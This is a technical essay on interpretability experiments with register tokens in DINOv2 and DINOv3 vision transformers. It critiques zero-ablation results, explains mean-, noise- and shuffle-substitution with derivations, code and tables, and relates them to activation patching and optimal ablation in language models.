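All of these results come from readouts that exclude the registers. In *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation*, Yellapragada, Thopalli and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on ImageNet using frozen DINOv2 models of three sizes. Instead of joining [CLS] to the average of the patch tokens, as is usual, they joined it to the average of the four registers.

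They then tested the classifiers on new ImageNet images and on three harder sets. ImageNet-A contains images selected because they fool existing classifiers, ImageNet-R contains artistic and other renditions of the objects, and ImageNet-S contains black-and-white sketches. These are the accuracies for the models trained with registers:

| Model | Joined to [CLS] | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-S |
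|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | patch average | 84.21% | 54.56% | 65.02% | 53.61% |
| Base | register average | 83.84% | 57.87% | 68.75% | 55.14% |
| Large | patch average | 86.7% | 73.65% | 76.31% | 61.86% |
| Large | register average | 85.82% | 75.33% | 79.2% | 62.82% |
| Giant | patch average | 87.1% | 75.38% | 79.05% | 62.90% |
| Giant | register average | 86.57% | 78.09% | 80.51% | 64.43% |

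The register average does slightly worse on ordinary ImageNet images but 1 to 4 points better on every harder set. A test on ordinary images alone would not have shown this advantage.

Yellapragada and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers could reject images from unrelated datasets. They set a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images and measured the share of unrelated images that it also accepted. With an energy score, which combines the classifier's outputs for all classes, the average share over six datasets fell from 28.6% to 23.0% for Base and from 24.8% to 21.6% for Large. For Giant it barely changed (21.3% to 20.9%).

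They conclude that registers aren't redundant and play a crucial role in robustness, but their design doesn't quite show this. They used the register average in place of the patch average, so some of the gain could come from leaving out the patches, and their results table has no [CLS]-only row to rule this out. They also didn't replace the registers' content.

Even so, their classifier makes the dependence question a different one. Let $c$ be the [CLS] vector and $\bar r$ the register average. The class scores are

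$$W_c\,c + W_r\,\bar r + b$$

Replacing the registers after the last block with another image's registers now changes the scores by $W_r(\bar r_{x'} - \bar r_x)$. If the classifier reads only [CLS], the same replacement in the same network does not change the scores. Whether the registers' final content matters therefore depends on the readout, and the size of any drop depends on how heavily the trained classifier weights the registers.

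*VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built registers into the task from the start. Its network takes several images of a scene and predicts the camera's position and a depth map for each. Every image has sixteen registers, a camera token and patch tokens. The patch tokens come from a vision transformer that starts with DINOv3's weights and continues to train. Some attention layers work within one image, and others connect all the images. In a quarter of the connecting layers, only the registers can exchange information between images. Later layers then pass that information to each image's other tokens.

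The part of the network that predicts the cameras reads the registers together with the camera tokens, so replacing the registers at the end could change the camera predictions directly. The depth maps should stay the same because they come from the grid of image tokens.

Wang and colleagues measured how restricting layers to registers affected accuracy, using the distance between predicted and true 3D points, averaged over six datasets. The error was 0.071 when all the connecting layers used every token and 0.073 when a quarter of them used only registers. Registers can apparently carry what the images need to exchange in those layers, although the images can still exchange information through other tokens in the remaining three quarters. Restricting all the connecting layers cut the time to process 1,000 images from 240.2 seconds to 11.7, but accuracy fell considerably.

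They didn't test the network with registers from another scene. In the fully restricted version, though, one image can affect another's depth map only through the registers, so any benefit the depth maps get from several views must come through the registers' content. Training also shapes these registers more directly than DINO's, because the camera predictions are computed from them. The finding that DINO's registers are interchangeable therefore gives little reason to expect the same here.

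## What zeroing a token does to the network

Zeroing a register removes two things at once. To separate them, write the register's activation at a given layer, for image $x$, as

$$r(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

where $\mu$ is the register's average activation over many images and $\delta(x)$ is what remains for this particular image. The average is the same for every image, so it can't help to tell a cat from a dog. All the image-specific content is in $\delta(x)$.

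Zeroing changes the register by $-\mu - \delta(x)$, removing both its fixed part $\mu$ and the part $\delta(x)$ that varies with the input. The claim that a task needs the register's content is only about $\delta(x)$, so a drop in accuracy doesn't support it unless losing $\mu$ alone would be harmless.

Losing $\mu$ probably harms the network. A linear layer computes $y = Wx + b$, where the bias $b$ holds no information about the input. Deleting $b$ still shifts every output, and the layers that follow have weights fitted to the original outputs. A register's average activation may work the same way for later blocks, which always received it during training.

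The lengths of the two parts determine which one makes up most of the change. Averaged over images,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r(x)\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta(x)\|^2$$

because $\delta(x)$ averages to zero and the cross term disappears. If $\mu$ had length 10 and $\delta(x)$ typically had length 2, the average squared change would be 104, and $\mu$ would account for 100 of it. Parodi and colleagues don't report these lengths, but anyone who repeats their experiment needs $\mu$ for mean-substitution anyway and could measure both. The lengths wouldn't settle the matter, since later blocks could respond strongly to a small $\delta(x)$ and weakly to a large $\mu$.

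### A zeroed register in the next block

The next block begins with LayerNorm. The mean and variance of a zero vector are both zero, so

$$\text{LN}(0) = \gamma \odot \frac{0 - 0}{\sqrt{0 + \epsilon}} + \beta = \beta$$

and the register enters attention as $\beta$, the learned bias vector of LayerNorm.

A zeroed register is very different from a faint version of the normal one. Before applying $\gamma$ and $\beta$, LayerNorm rescales every ordinary token to length $\sqrt{D}$ (about 19.6 in ViT-S). This includes a register shrunk to a hundredth of its length, as long as its variance stays well above $\epsilon$. Rescaling leaves a zero vector at length 0, which no ordinary token has after this step.

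The zeroed register's key and value are then

$$k_0 = W_K\,\beta, \qquad v_0 = W_V\,\beta$$

plus the bias vectors of the two maps, in models that have them. They are the same for every image, but so are the key and value of a register fixed at $\mu$. What sets $k_0$ and $v_0$ apart is that the network never met them in training. Zeroing also makes the registers identical to one another, so four slots that normally have four different keys and values now have four copies of one.

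The new key changes the register's score, and through the softmax it changes every other token's weight. Suppose that [CLS] has a score of 4 for one register and 0 for each of 196 patches. Since $e^4 \approx 54.6$, the register's weight is

$$\frac{54.6}{54.6 + 196} \approx 21.8\%$$

If zeroing lowers the register's score to 0, its weight falls to 1/197, or 0.5%. Each patch's weight rises by about 27%, from 1/250.6 to 1/197. Masking the register would raise the patch weights by 28%, so in this example zeroing changes attention in much the same way as masking.

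But the score need not fall to 0, because it depends on the dot product of each query with $k_0$, which training did not constrain to stay low. If the score rose to 6, the zeroed register would receive 67% of the attention, leaving the patches with 33% instead of 78%.

Let $v_r$ be the register's normal value and $\bar v$ the average value of the patches. When the score falls from 4 to 0, what [CLS] receives changes as follows:

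$$0.218\,v_r + 0.782\,\bar v \quad\longrightarrow\quad 0.005\,v_0 + 0.995\,\bar v$$

Even if $v_r$ is the same for every image, [CLS] loses a contribution it normally gets and receives more from the patches. The patch tokens also attend to the register, so they change too and carry the change into the next block, where the register slots again hold zeros.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that attention sinks in language models suppress mixing among the other tokens. If registers do the same in vision transformers, zeroing them would make the patches mix more than they did in training.

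All of this is distribution shift, and the objection predates the work on registers. Parodi and colleagues cite Hase, Xie and Bansal, who wrote in 2021 about the out-of-distribution problem in feature-importance explanations. Scoring a feature by removing it mixes the model's response to the missing feature with its response to an unfamiliar input.

Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty with lesions. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording disabled single transistors in a microprocessor to find which ones it needed to run the game Donkey Kong. The transistors it needed didn't necessarily compute anything specific to the game.

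### How much performance drops

Parodi and colleagues zeroed all four registers after every block. These are the losses in percentage points:

| Task | DINOv2 with registers, ViT-S | DINOv3, ViT-S | DINOv2 with registers, ViT-B | DINOv3, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 18.9 | 36.6 | 19.3 | 36.5 |
| Segmentation | 9.6 | 30.9 | 8.2 | 23.8 |
| Correspondence, synthetic pairs | 4.8 | 21.1 | 7.9 | 15.8 |
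| Correspondence, real photographs | 9.5 | 18.8 | 12.3 | 18.8 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the small models' classification losses are 17.0 to 20.9 points for DINOv2 and 34.8 to 38.3 for DINOv3. On synthetic correspondence, the small DINOv2 falls from 69.1% (68.4 to 69.9) to 64.3% (63.4 to 65.2), and the small DINOv3 from 78.9% (78.2 to 79.8) to 57.8% (56.5 to 59.2). Segmentation scores varied by less than 0.2 points across three random seeds for training the classifier.

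Because the intervals are narrow, sampling error can't explain the losses. But the experiment precisely measured only the combined effect of losing $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$.

The same caution applies to comparisons between models. Zeroing the registers costs the small DINOv3 17.7 points more in classification than the small DINOv2 ($p < 0.001$, permutation test). DINOv3 might rely more on the image information in its registers, or the zeros might just disrupt its later blocks more.

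Retrieval is the exception, dropping by only 0.6 points from 99.6% in the small DINOv2 with registers, although it reads the same [CLS] token as classification. So zeroing the registers can't have wiped the information about the image from [CLS]. Retrieval is easier than classification because it only requires matching two views of one photograph. It also compares two [CLS] vectors from the same damaged network, so a shift that affects every image alike may do little harm.

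### How much attention changes

Parodi and colleagues also measured how far zeroing rearranges attention, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For one receiving token in one head, let $p_j$ be the normal attention weight on token $j$, $q_j$ the weight under ablation, and $m_j = (p_j + q_j)/2$ their average. Then

$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j \ln\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

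The divergence is 0 when the two sets of weights are the same and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when no token has weight in both. It is about 0.07 in the example above, where the register's share falls from 21.8% to 0.5%.

Parodi and colleagues averaged the divergence over heads and 1,000 images. They don't state the base of the logarithm. Base 2 would make every value 1.44 times as large as the natural logarithm does, but it wouldn't affect the ratio between two conditions. At the last layer they found these values:

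| Model | Registers zeroed | Registers set to their mean |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers, ViT-S | 0.144 | 0.005 |
| DINOv3, ViT-S | 0.177 | 0.001 |
| DINOv2 with registers, ViT-B | 0.232 | 0.009 |
| DINOv3, ViT-B | 0.183 | 0.002 |

Zeroing disturbs attention 29 times as much as mean-substitution in the small DINOv2 and more than 100 times as much in the small DINOv3. (Parodi and colleagues give the second ratio as 177 in one version of their supplement and 253 in the other, probably because 0.001 is rounded.) Mean-substitution removes $\delta(x)$ and keeps $\mu$, so nearly all of the disturbance from zeroing comes from losing $\mu$. The measure covers only the attention weights, and two networks could attend to the same tokens but still pass on different values.

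Zeros don't have this effect on every token. Zeroing [CLS] gives a divergence of only 0.026 in the small DINOv2 with registers and 0.010 in the small DINOv3.

Under register zeroing, the divergence is exactly zero at the first layer, where the input hasn't changed yet, and it grows with depth. Parodi and colleagues attribute the growth to a cascade, in which damage from one block causes further damage in the next. That is plausible, but the divergence also has two other reasons to grow. The procedure inserts new zeros after every block, and [CLS] normally pays more attention to the registers in later blocks, so zeroing them there disturbs more of its attention. To isolate the cascade, one could zero the registers after a single early block and restore their normal values in all later ones. Any divergence in the later blocks would then come from damage to the other tokens.

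### Zeroing one register at a time

The team also zeroed the registers one at a time. In the small DINOv2, zeroing R2 lowers classification accuracy by 4.9 points, and zeroing any other register lowers it by less than 0.2. The four losses add up to 5.2 points, far less than the 18.9 points lost when all four are zeroed together. In the small DINOv3, the single losses add up to 7.0 points, compared with 36.6 for zeroing all four together. Parodi and colleagues found the same pattern in the larger DINOv3, where the single losses are 1.7, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.9 points and the joint loss is 36.5.

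The proposed explanation is that four zero vectors produce a much larger distribution shift than one. But the same pattern would appear if all four registers held copies of something the task needed, because the network could then lose any one of them without much harm but couldn't lose them all. Zeroing can't distinguish between these explanations.

The softmax alone accounts for little of the gap. Suppose that four registers share the 21.8% of attention equally. Lowering one register's score to 0 raises the patch weights by about 5%, and lowering all four raises them by about 25%, only slightly more than four times as much. The accuracy metric may account for more of the gap, because it changes only when a wrong class scores highest. A small disturbance can leave the right class ahead for most images even when one four or five times as large would not.

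It is unclear whether the loss from zeroing R2 comes from losing class information. Parodi and colleagues report that R2 has the most decodable class information of the DINOv2 registers, which would fit that explanation, but in an earlier article Parodi and Segado describe its probe accuracy as low. Zeroing R2 also disturbs attention the most, with a divergence of 0.062 compared with 0.020 to 0.025 for the other three registers, so distribution shift could explain the loss regardless of what information R2 holds.

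In DINOv3, the divergence is 0.076 for R3 and between 0.006 and 0.022 for the other registers, including R1, the register that [CLS] attends to most in the last block. So a register's normal share of attention doesn't reliably predict how much zeroing it will disturb the rest. R1's slot may keep much of its share when zeroed, or the average may include many tokens that attend to R1 less than [CLS] does.

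### Zeroing random patches instead

As a negative control, Parodi and colleagues zeroed four randomly chosen patch tokens, using five random seeds. In the small models, classification accuracy fell by 0.8 points for DINOv2 without registers, 1.0 for DINOv2 with registers and 0.5 for DINOv3. In the larger models, the losses were 0.3, 0.0 and 2.3 points, respectively. They conclude that register positions are "uniquely vulnerable".

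The control does rule out one simple explanation, which is that any four zero vectors in the list would wreck the network. It can't show that registers are special beyond the attention they draw, because the random patches draw so little. In the last block of the small DINOv3, 29.1% of [CLS]'s attention goes to the four registers. At most 70.9% goes to the 196 patches, so four random patches get about

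$$\frac{4}{196} \times 70.9\% \approx 1.4\%$$

on average, a twentieth of the registers' share. Neighbouring patches also tend to resemble each other, so the network can probably recover most of what it loses with any four of them.

Matching the registers' share of attention by zeroing more patches would take about 80 of the 196, which would remove a large part of the image. It would be better to zero a few patches that already draw a lot of attention, such as the outlier tokens in DINOv2 models of size ViT-L and above without registers. If zeroing four outliers did as much damage as zeroing four registers, the damage would come from removing high-attention tokens rather than from anything specific to the register slots.

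### Large constant activations

Language models provide direct evidence that a network can depend heavily on activations that hardly vary. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied single entries of a token's vector that are at least about 1,000 times larger than the median entry. LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, has at most four of these among roughly 40,000 entries in a short text. They occur in the first token and in the first full stop or line break.

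These entries are nearly the same for every text. Over 100 texts, the largest entry averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, so $\mu$ is about 18 times as large as a typical $\delta$. The median entry was about 0.2.

Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the network run normally. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks:

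| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting four activations to zero ruins LLaMA2-7B's performance, but setting them to their averages has almost no effect. The network depends on these activations being large, not on the small differences in their values between texts. The zeroing result alone could wrongly suggest that the four activations hold indispensable information about the text.

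Sun and colleagues also ran a negative control, in which they zeroed an equal number of entries of about median size and found no drop in performance. This control has the same weakness as the random patches, since it changes each entry by about 0.2 instead of by hundreds or thousands.

Normalisation helps to explain the collapse. LLaMA2 divides each token's vector by its root mean square, which is similar to LayerNorm. A single entry of 2,557 in a vector of 4,096 entries makes the root mean square at least about 40, so the division shrinks the ordinary entries to almost nothing. Zeroing the massive entries makes the divisor far smaller, so the ordinary entries reach the attention step many times larger than they ever were in training.

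Tokens with massive activations also attract most of the attention, and they pass nearly the same information to every token that attends to them. Sun and colleagues therefore describe them as biases in attention. To test this, they trained a version of the language model GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every head, independent of the input. The massive activations disappeared, and the model predicted text as well as the standard version. A register whose $\delta(x)$ has no effect on later blocks would likewise act as an extra key and value that are the same for every input.

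*Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* describes massive activations in language models as producing nearly constant internal vectors that act as implicit parameters. If so, zeroing these activations is more like deleting weights than hiding part of the input.

The same result holds in at least one vision transformer. Sun and colleagues overwrote the two largest activations at layer 13 of CLIP ViT-L, a model trained on images with text. Setting these activations to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 59.8%, while setting them to their means left it at 75.5%.

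These results don't match the DINO experiments exactly, because Sun and colleagues changed a few entries at one layer, while Parodi and colleagues overwrote whole tokens after every block. Sun and colleagues also found no massive activations in the small DINOv2 without registers, so extreme values may not be what makes zeroing harmful in models of that size. Still, they found that fixing DINOv2's registers at their means leaves accuracy almost unchanged even in the small model, which suggests that an average can matter to later blocks even when its values aren't extreme.

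## Building the mean, noise and shuffle replacements

To test whether a task needs a register's image-specific content, the experimenter has to remove $\delta(x)$ but keep $\mu$. Parodi and colleagues tried filling the register slots with the registers' average, with random values around that average, and with registers from other images. All three replacements break the link to the image, but they differ in how closely the new vector resembles a real register.

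Each register has its own average at each depth, so the notation needs two more labels. For register $i$ after block $\ell$,

$$r_{i,\ell}(x) = \mu_{i,\ell} + \delta_{i,\ell}(x)$$

### The three procedures

Mean- and noise-substitution both start with a calibration run:

1. Take a random sample of images. Parodi and colleagues used 5,000.
2. Run them through the unmodified network and record every register after every block.
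3. For each register and block, compute the average $\mu_{i,\ell}$ and the standard deviation of each of the $D$ entries. Together, the standard deviations form a vector $\sigma_{i,\ell}$.

*Mean-substitution* gives every image the same registers:

1. Run a test image through block $\ell$.
2. Overwrite each register with its average: $\tilde r_{i,\ell} = \mu_{i,\ell}$.
3. Run the next block and overwrite the registers again, using the averages for that block. Continue to the last block, then score the task.

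*Noise-substitution* adds random variation of the usual size:

1. Run a test image through block $\ell$.
2. For each register, draw a vector $\varepsilon$ of $D$ independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Overwrite the register with $\tilde r_{i,\ell} = \mu_{i,\ell} + \sigma_{i,\ell} \odot \varepsilon$.
4. Repeat after every block with a new $\varepsilon$, then score the task.

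*Shuffling* uses the registers of a different image, the donor:

1. Choose a donor $x'$ for each test image $x$.
2. Run the donor through the unmodified network and store its registers after every block.
3. Run the test image and overwrite its registers after each block with the donor's: $\tilde r_{i,\ell} = \mu_{i,\ell} + \delta_{i,\ell}(x')$. Then score the task.

In PyTorch, the software library that Parodi and colleagues used, a forward hook is a function that runs after a chosen part of the network and can change its output. One hook per block is enough for all three replacements:

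```
hook(block l, output h):             # h has shape images × tokens × D
    if mode is "mean":
        new = mu[l]                  # 4 × D, the same for every image
    if mode is "noise":
        new = mu[l] + sigma[l] * random_normal(images, 4, D)
    if mode is "shuffle":
        new = stored[l][donor]       # the registers of each image's donor
    h[:, 1:5] = new                  # slot 0 is [CLS], slots 1–4 are registers
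    return h
```

Writing each image's own recorded registers back into their slots is a useful test of the hook. The final output should stay the same apart from rounding. If it changes, the code may be writing to the wrong slots or using values from a neighbouring block.

### What each replacement keeps

| Property of real registers | Mean | Noise | Shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of each entry | kept | kept | kept |
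| Variance of each entry | destroyed | kept | kept |
| Correlations between entries | destroyed | destroyed | kept |
| Agreement among the four registers | destroyed | destroyed | kept if all four come from one donor |
| Agreement across layers | destroyed | destroyed | kept if the donor is the same throughout |
| Link to the image | destroyed | destroyed | destroyed |

"Agreement" here refers to relationships among the deviations $\delta$. The four registers of one image may deviate from their averages in related ways, and a deviation after one block mostly carries over to the next because each block adds to the register's existing value. Mean-substitution sets every deviation to zero, which removes these relationships.

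An average activation can be one that no image produces. For example, if an entry is 3 for half of all images and −3 for the other half, its average is 0. Noise substitution would also produce many values near 0. Shuffling avoids this problem because every value it uses comes from a real image.

Noise can also be implausible even when each entry looks normal on its own. Suppose two entries of a register are always equal and each has a variance of 1. Their difference is 0 for every image. Noise-substitution draws the entries independently, so the difference has a variance of 2, and a later block that responds to the difference receives values that never occurred in training.

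Drawing noise with the same correlations as the register would fix this. The experimenter estimates the register's $D \times D$ covariance matrix $\Sigma$, finds a matrix $L$ with $LL^\top = \Sigma$, and uses $\mu + L\varepsilon$ as the replacement. This takes more calibration images. With $D = 384$, a sample of 100 images can capture variation in at most 99 directions, but 5,000 images would be plenty.

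### How far each replacement moves a register

Suppose that $\|\mu\|^2 = 90$ and $\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2 = 10$ for some register and layer. The expected squared distance between the original activation and its replacement is then:

| Replacement | Change to the register | Expected squared displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $-\delta(x)$ | 10 |
| Noise | $\sigma \odot \varepsilon - \delta(x)$ | 10 + 10 = 20 |
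| Shuffle | $\delta(x') - \delta(x)$ | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Zero | $-\mu - \delta(x)$ | 90 + 10 = 100 |

The noise contributes 10 because the variances of its entries add up to $\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2$. The cross terms disappear because $\delta(x)$ averages to zero and is independent of both the noise and the donor's deviation.

Mean-substitution changes the register least because it removes the image's deviation from the mean without adding a new one. Noise and shuffling change the register by the same amount on average, but shuffling replaces it with a real register from another image.

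Zeroing moves a register further than shuffling only when $\|\mu\|^2$ is larger than $\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2$. If $\|\mu\|^2$ were 10 and $\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2$ were 90, the expected squared distance would be 90 for mean-substitution, 100 for zeroing, and 180 for noise and shuffling.

### Calibrating the averages

The number of calibration images hardly matters for mean-substitution. Parodi and colleagues varied it from 100 to 5,000, and classification accuracy stayed between 67.0% and 67.1% for the small DINOv2 with registers and between 62.0% and 62.1% for the small DINOv3.

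This is expected, because an average over $N$ independent images misses the true $\mu$ by an expected squared distance of $\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2 / N$. In the example above, that is 0.1 for 100 images and 0.002 for 5,000, far less than the expected squared displacement of 10 that mean-substitution causes. Standard deviations need a few more images. If the entries are normally distributed, the typical error is about 7% with 100 images and 1% with 5,000.

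Pooling the averages is a much worse mistake than using too few images. Suppose that R1, R3 and R4 have the same average, that R2's average is at right angles to it, and that both have a squared length of 90. The pooled average lies three quarters of the way from R2's average to that of the others, so the expected squared displacement of R2 is

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 (90 + 90) + 10 \approx 111$$

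which is more than zeroing would cause. The small DINOv2 may not be far from this case. *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers* reports a cosine similarity of only 0.11 between R2 and the other registers, which resemble one another much more. A pooled average could therefore harm performance for the same reason that zeros do, and the experimenter might wrongly blame the missing content.

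Pooling over layers causes a similar problem. A register's length and direction change as blocks add to it, so an average over all depths may not resemble the register at any one depth.

The sample should also match the test images. If the files are in class order, the first 100 may show only two classes, and their average could push the network towards those classes. The average still contains no information about any individual test image, because every image receives the same vector.

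### One donor or many

The shuffle described above takes its donors' registers from an earlier, unmodified run. Parodi and colleagues instead permute the registers among the images in a batch, with a new permutation at each layer. A hook that does this permutes the current contents of the register slots, which permutations at earlier layers have already changed.

Suppose image A receives image B's register after one block. The next block adds an update from A's patches, and the next permutation passes the sum to image C. After ten blocks, the register combines updates from about ten images and isn't the real register of any of them.

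Mixing updates from different images can make the shuffle test milder. Suppose each block adds an image-specific update of length 1, and the updates for any one image all point the same way. After ten blocks, a normal register is a distance of 10 from its average, or a squared distance of 100. The sum of ten updates from ten unrelated images has an expected squared length of only 10. The mixed register is therefore closer to the average, which makes the shuffle more like mean-substitution.

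Using stored registers from one donor image at every layer is a harder test than changing the donor at each layer. With one donor, the other tokens can attend to information about the same wrong image after every block, so any effect on them can accumulate. Effects from different donors are more likely to cancel out. Ideally, an experimenter would run both versions, because a drop that appears only with a constant donor would suggest that the later blocks respond to the registers' content.

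Reusing a single permutation in the hook does not keep each image's donor constant. If the hook swaps the registers of images A and B after every block, A's register goes to B and then returns to A, still carrying what it first took up from A's patches. Storing the donors' registers in advance avoids this.

### Problems with shuffling inside a batch

A random permutation gives each of the $n$ images in a batch a $1/n$ chance of keeping its own registers, so on average one image per batch keeps them, whatever the batch size. That is 3.1% of a batch of 32 and 0.4% of a batch of 256.

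One unchanged image in a batch has little effect on the score. If wrong registers lower accuracy by 20 points, the measured drop in a batch of 32 with one unchanged image would be about 19.4 points. Choosing donors by shifting the batch of $n$ images by a random number of places between 1 and $n - 1$ avoids this error. But in a batch of one, any permutation leaves the image with its own registers, so accuracy would stay the same whether or not the model depends on them.

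The order of the images matters much more. PyTorch's standard loader for image folders lists the files class by class and keeps that order by default. The classification data have 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, or 50 per class if the classes are equal in size. In class order, a batch of 32 contains only one or two classes, so about 79% of the images would receive registers from their own class. With a batch of 256, about 18% would. In random order, the share would be close to 0.1%, plus the images that the shuffle leaves in place.

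If the donors come from the same class, the registers can still supply the correct class information, which the shuffle should remove. Same-class donors are useful only when the experimenter wants to keep the class and change everything else.

Parodi and colleagues give a batch size of 256 for training the classifier, but their supplement doesn't specify the batch size or image order for the shuffled runs. Both could be checked in the data loader in their released code. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on these details, since mean- and noise-substitution need no donors and also preserve performance.

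Retrieval and synthetic correspondence have a related problem because both use two views of the same photograph. If the two views are in one batch, one can become the other's donor and supply registers that describe the right picture. Choosing donors from the whole dataset and excluding other views of the same photograph is safer. Recording which donor each image received makes it easy to check the share of same-class donors.

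### The same methods in language models

Language model researchers call the general method *activation patching*. They run the network on one input, save an activation, and insert it while the network processes another input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If inserting an activation from the first prompt changes the answer to the second from "Rome" to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the new answer in that context.

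*Resample ablation* removes information with the same operation, replacing an activation with the one from a randomly chosen input. Shuffling is therefore resample ablation applied to registers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists it alongside zero-, mean- and random ablation, and describes it as effective at keeping a model's behaviour consistent because it changes the data distribution relatively little.

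Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also generally prefer activations from another input. They consider the mean only slightly more principled than zero. Using another input lets the experimenter choose what changes. For example, replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, and replacing it with an Italian translation changes only the language.

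Patching can be done in two directions. Inserting activations from a changed input into a normal run tests whether the original activations were necessary for the behaviour. Inserting normal activations into a run on the changed input tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Shuffling registers tests necessity, but it can miss a register whose content is also available elsewhere.

To confirm a hypothesis, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend inputs that vary everything relevant to it. Random donor images are suitable for testing the claim that no image-specific content matters, because they usually differ from the test image in class, colour and layout at once.

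In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared swapping a key word in the input for a similar one, such as one landmark for another, with adding random noise to the word's vector. The noise had three times the standard deviation of normal word vectors. After each change, they restored single components to see which ones brought back the right answer.

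Zhang and Nanda got different results from adding noise and swapping words. When they looked for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, the largest effect was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words. In another task, noise made an attention head appear harmful, although earlier work had found that the head helps. They suspect that noise gives the layers inputs outside the training distribution. They describe their evidence as tentative but recommend swapping words.

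This objection is weaker against the noise in the register experiments, because Zhang and Nanda added large noise to the original vector, while noise-substitution discards the original and draws a new vector with the usual variance. In the displacement example, adding noise at three times the standard deviation would give an expected squared displacement of $9 \times 10 = 90$, compared with 20 for noise-substitution. But both methods ignore correlations between entries.

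Even a real register can be mismatched with the test image's patches if it comes from another image, because that combination never occurred in training. No replacement fully avoids this problem. A register that fit the patches perfectly would have to reflect what they show, which would restore information about the image.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, name the two ways a replacement can do harm. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the input, and only this kind of harm is evidence about whether the network needs the content. *Spoofing* is harm from what the new value inserts, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or may conflict with the information in the network's other components.

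An ablation is *total* if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zeros, means, matched noise and registers from independently chosen donors all qualify. A shuffle within class-ordered batches doesn't qualify, because the donor's class depends on the image's class.

All total ablations delete everything the component holds about the input. If one does less damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore look for the constant that does the least damage:

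$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x; a),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the network's normal output, $M(x; a)$ is its output when the component holds $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. The expected loss under any random replacement independent of $x$ is an average of the expected losses at the values it might take, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. No total ablation therefore has a lower expected loss than $a^*$. There is no formula for $a^*$, but Li and Janson approximate it by starting at the mean and adjusting it with gradient descent.

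They tested this on GPT-2-small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated the model's attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time. As a reference, they used counterfactual ablation, which replaces an activation with the one from the same sentence with different names.

| Method | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's loss, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
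|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, spoofing accounts for at least 89% of the loss from zeroing and at least 82% of the loss from resampling, even though resampling uses real activations. Resampling also tends to do more damage than mean replacement, which fits the larger displacement in the example above. The advice to prefer activations from other inputs should therefore note that these activations, though plausible on their own, can give the network false information about the input.

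The differences remain when many components change at once, as all four registers do after every block. Li and Janson searched for small sets of connections that could do the task with the inputs from all other connections replaced by constants or resampled values. With 1,000 connections left intact, the loss was 62% lower with optimal constants than with means and 88% lower than with resampled activations.

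Shuffling registers is more informative when it does no harm. A drop in performance could come from deleting the original content or from spoofing, so it wouldn't prove that the task needs that content. Optimal ablation would help in that case, by replacing the registers with a trained constant for each register and layer. If the drop disappeared, the missing content couldn't have caused it, because the constants hold no information about the individual image.

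Replacing four registers after eleven blocks in ViT-S would require training 44 constant vectors, or 16,896 parameters, so the final score should come from images not used to train them. Mean-substitution hardly lowers the DINO models' performance, so optimal constants can recover little there. They would be more useful for tokens or tasks where mean-substitution lowers performance noticeably.

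## What the replacements show for register tokens

Parodi and colleagues ran all three replacements on the registers of DINOv2 and DINOv3, and every score stayed within one percentage point of normal. These are the results for the small models, in per cent, with zeroing for comparison. "DINOv2" here means the version with registers, and correspondence is measured on the synthetic pairs.

| Register slots hold | Classification, DINOv2 | Classification, DINOv3 | Correspondence, DINOv2 | Correspondence, DINOv3 | Segmentation, DINOv2 | Segmentation, DINOv3 |
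|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| their own values | 67.3 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 78.9 | 71.3 | 78.5 |
| the mean | 67.0 | 62.1 | 68.8 | 78.8 | 71.6 | 78.6 |
| noise | 67.0 | 62.0 | 68.7 | 78.7 | 71.5 | 78.6 |
| another image's registers | 67.8 | 62.0 | 68.5 | 78.6 | 71.2 | 78.6 |
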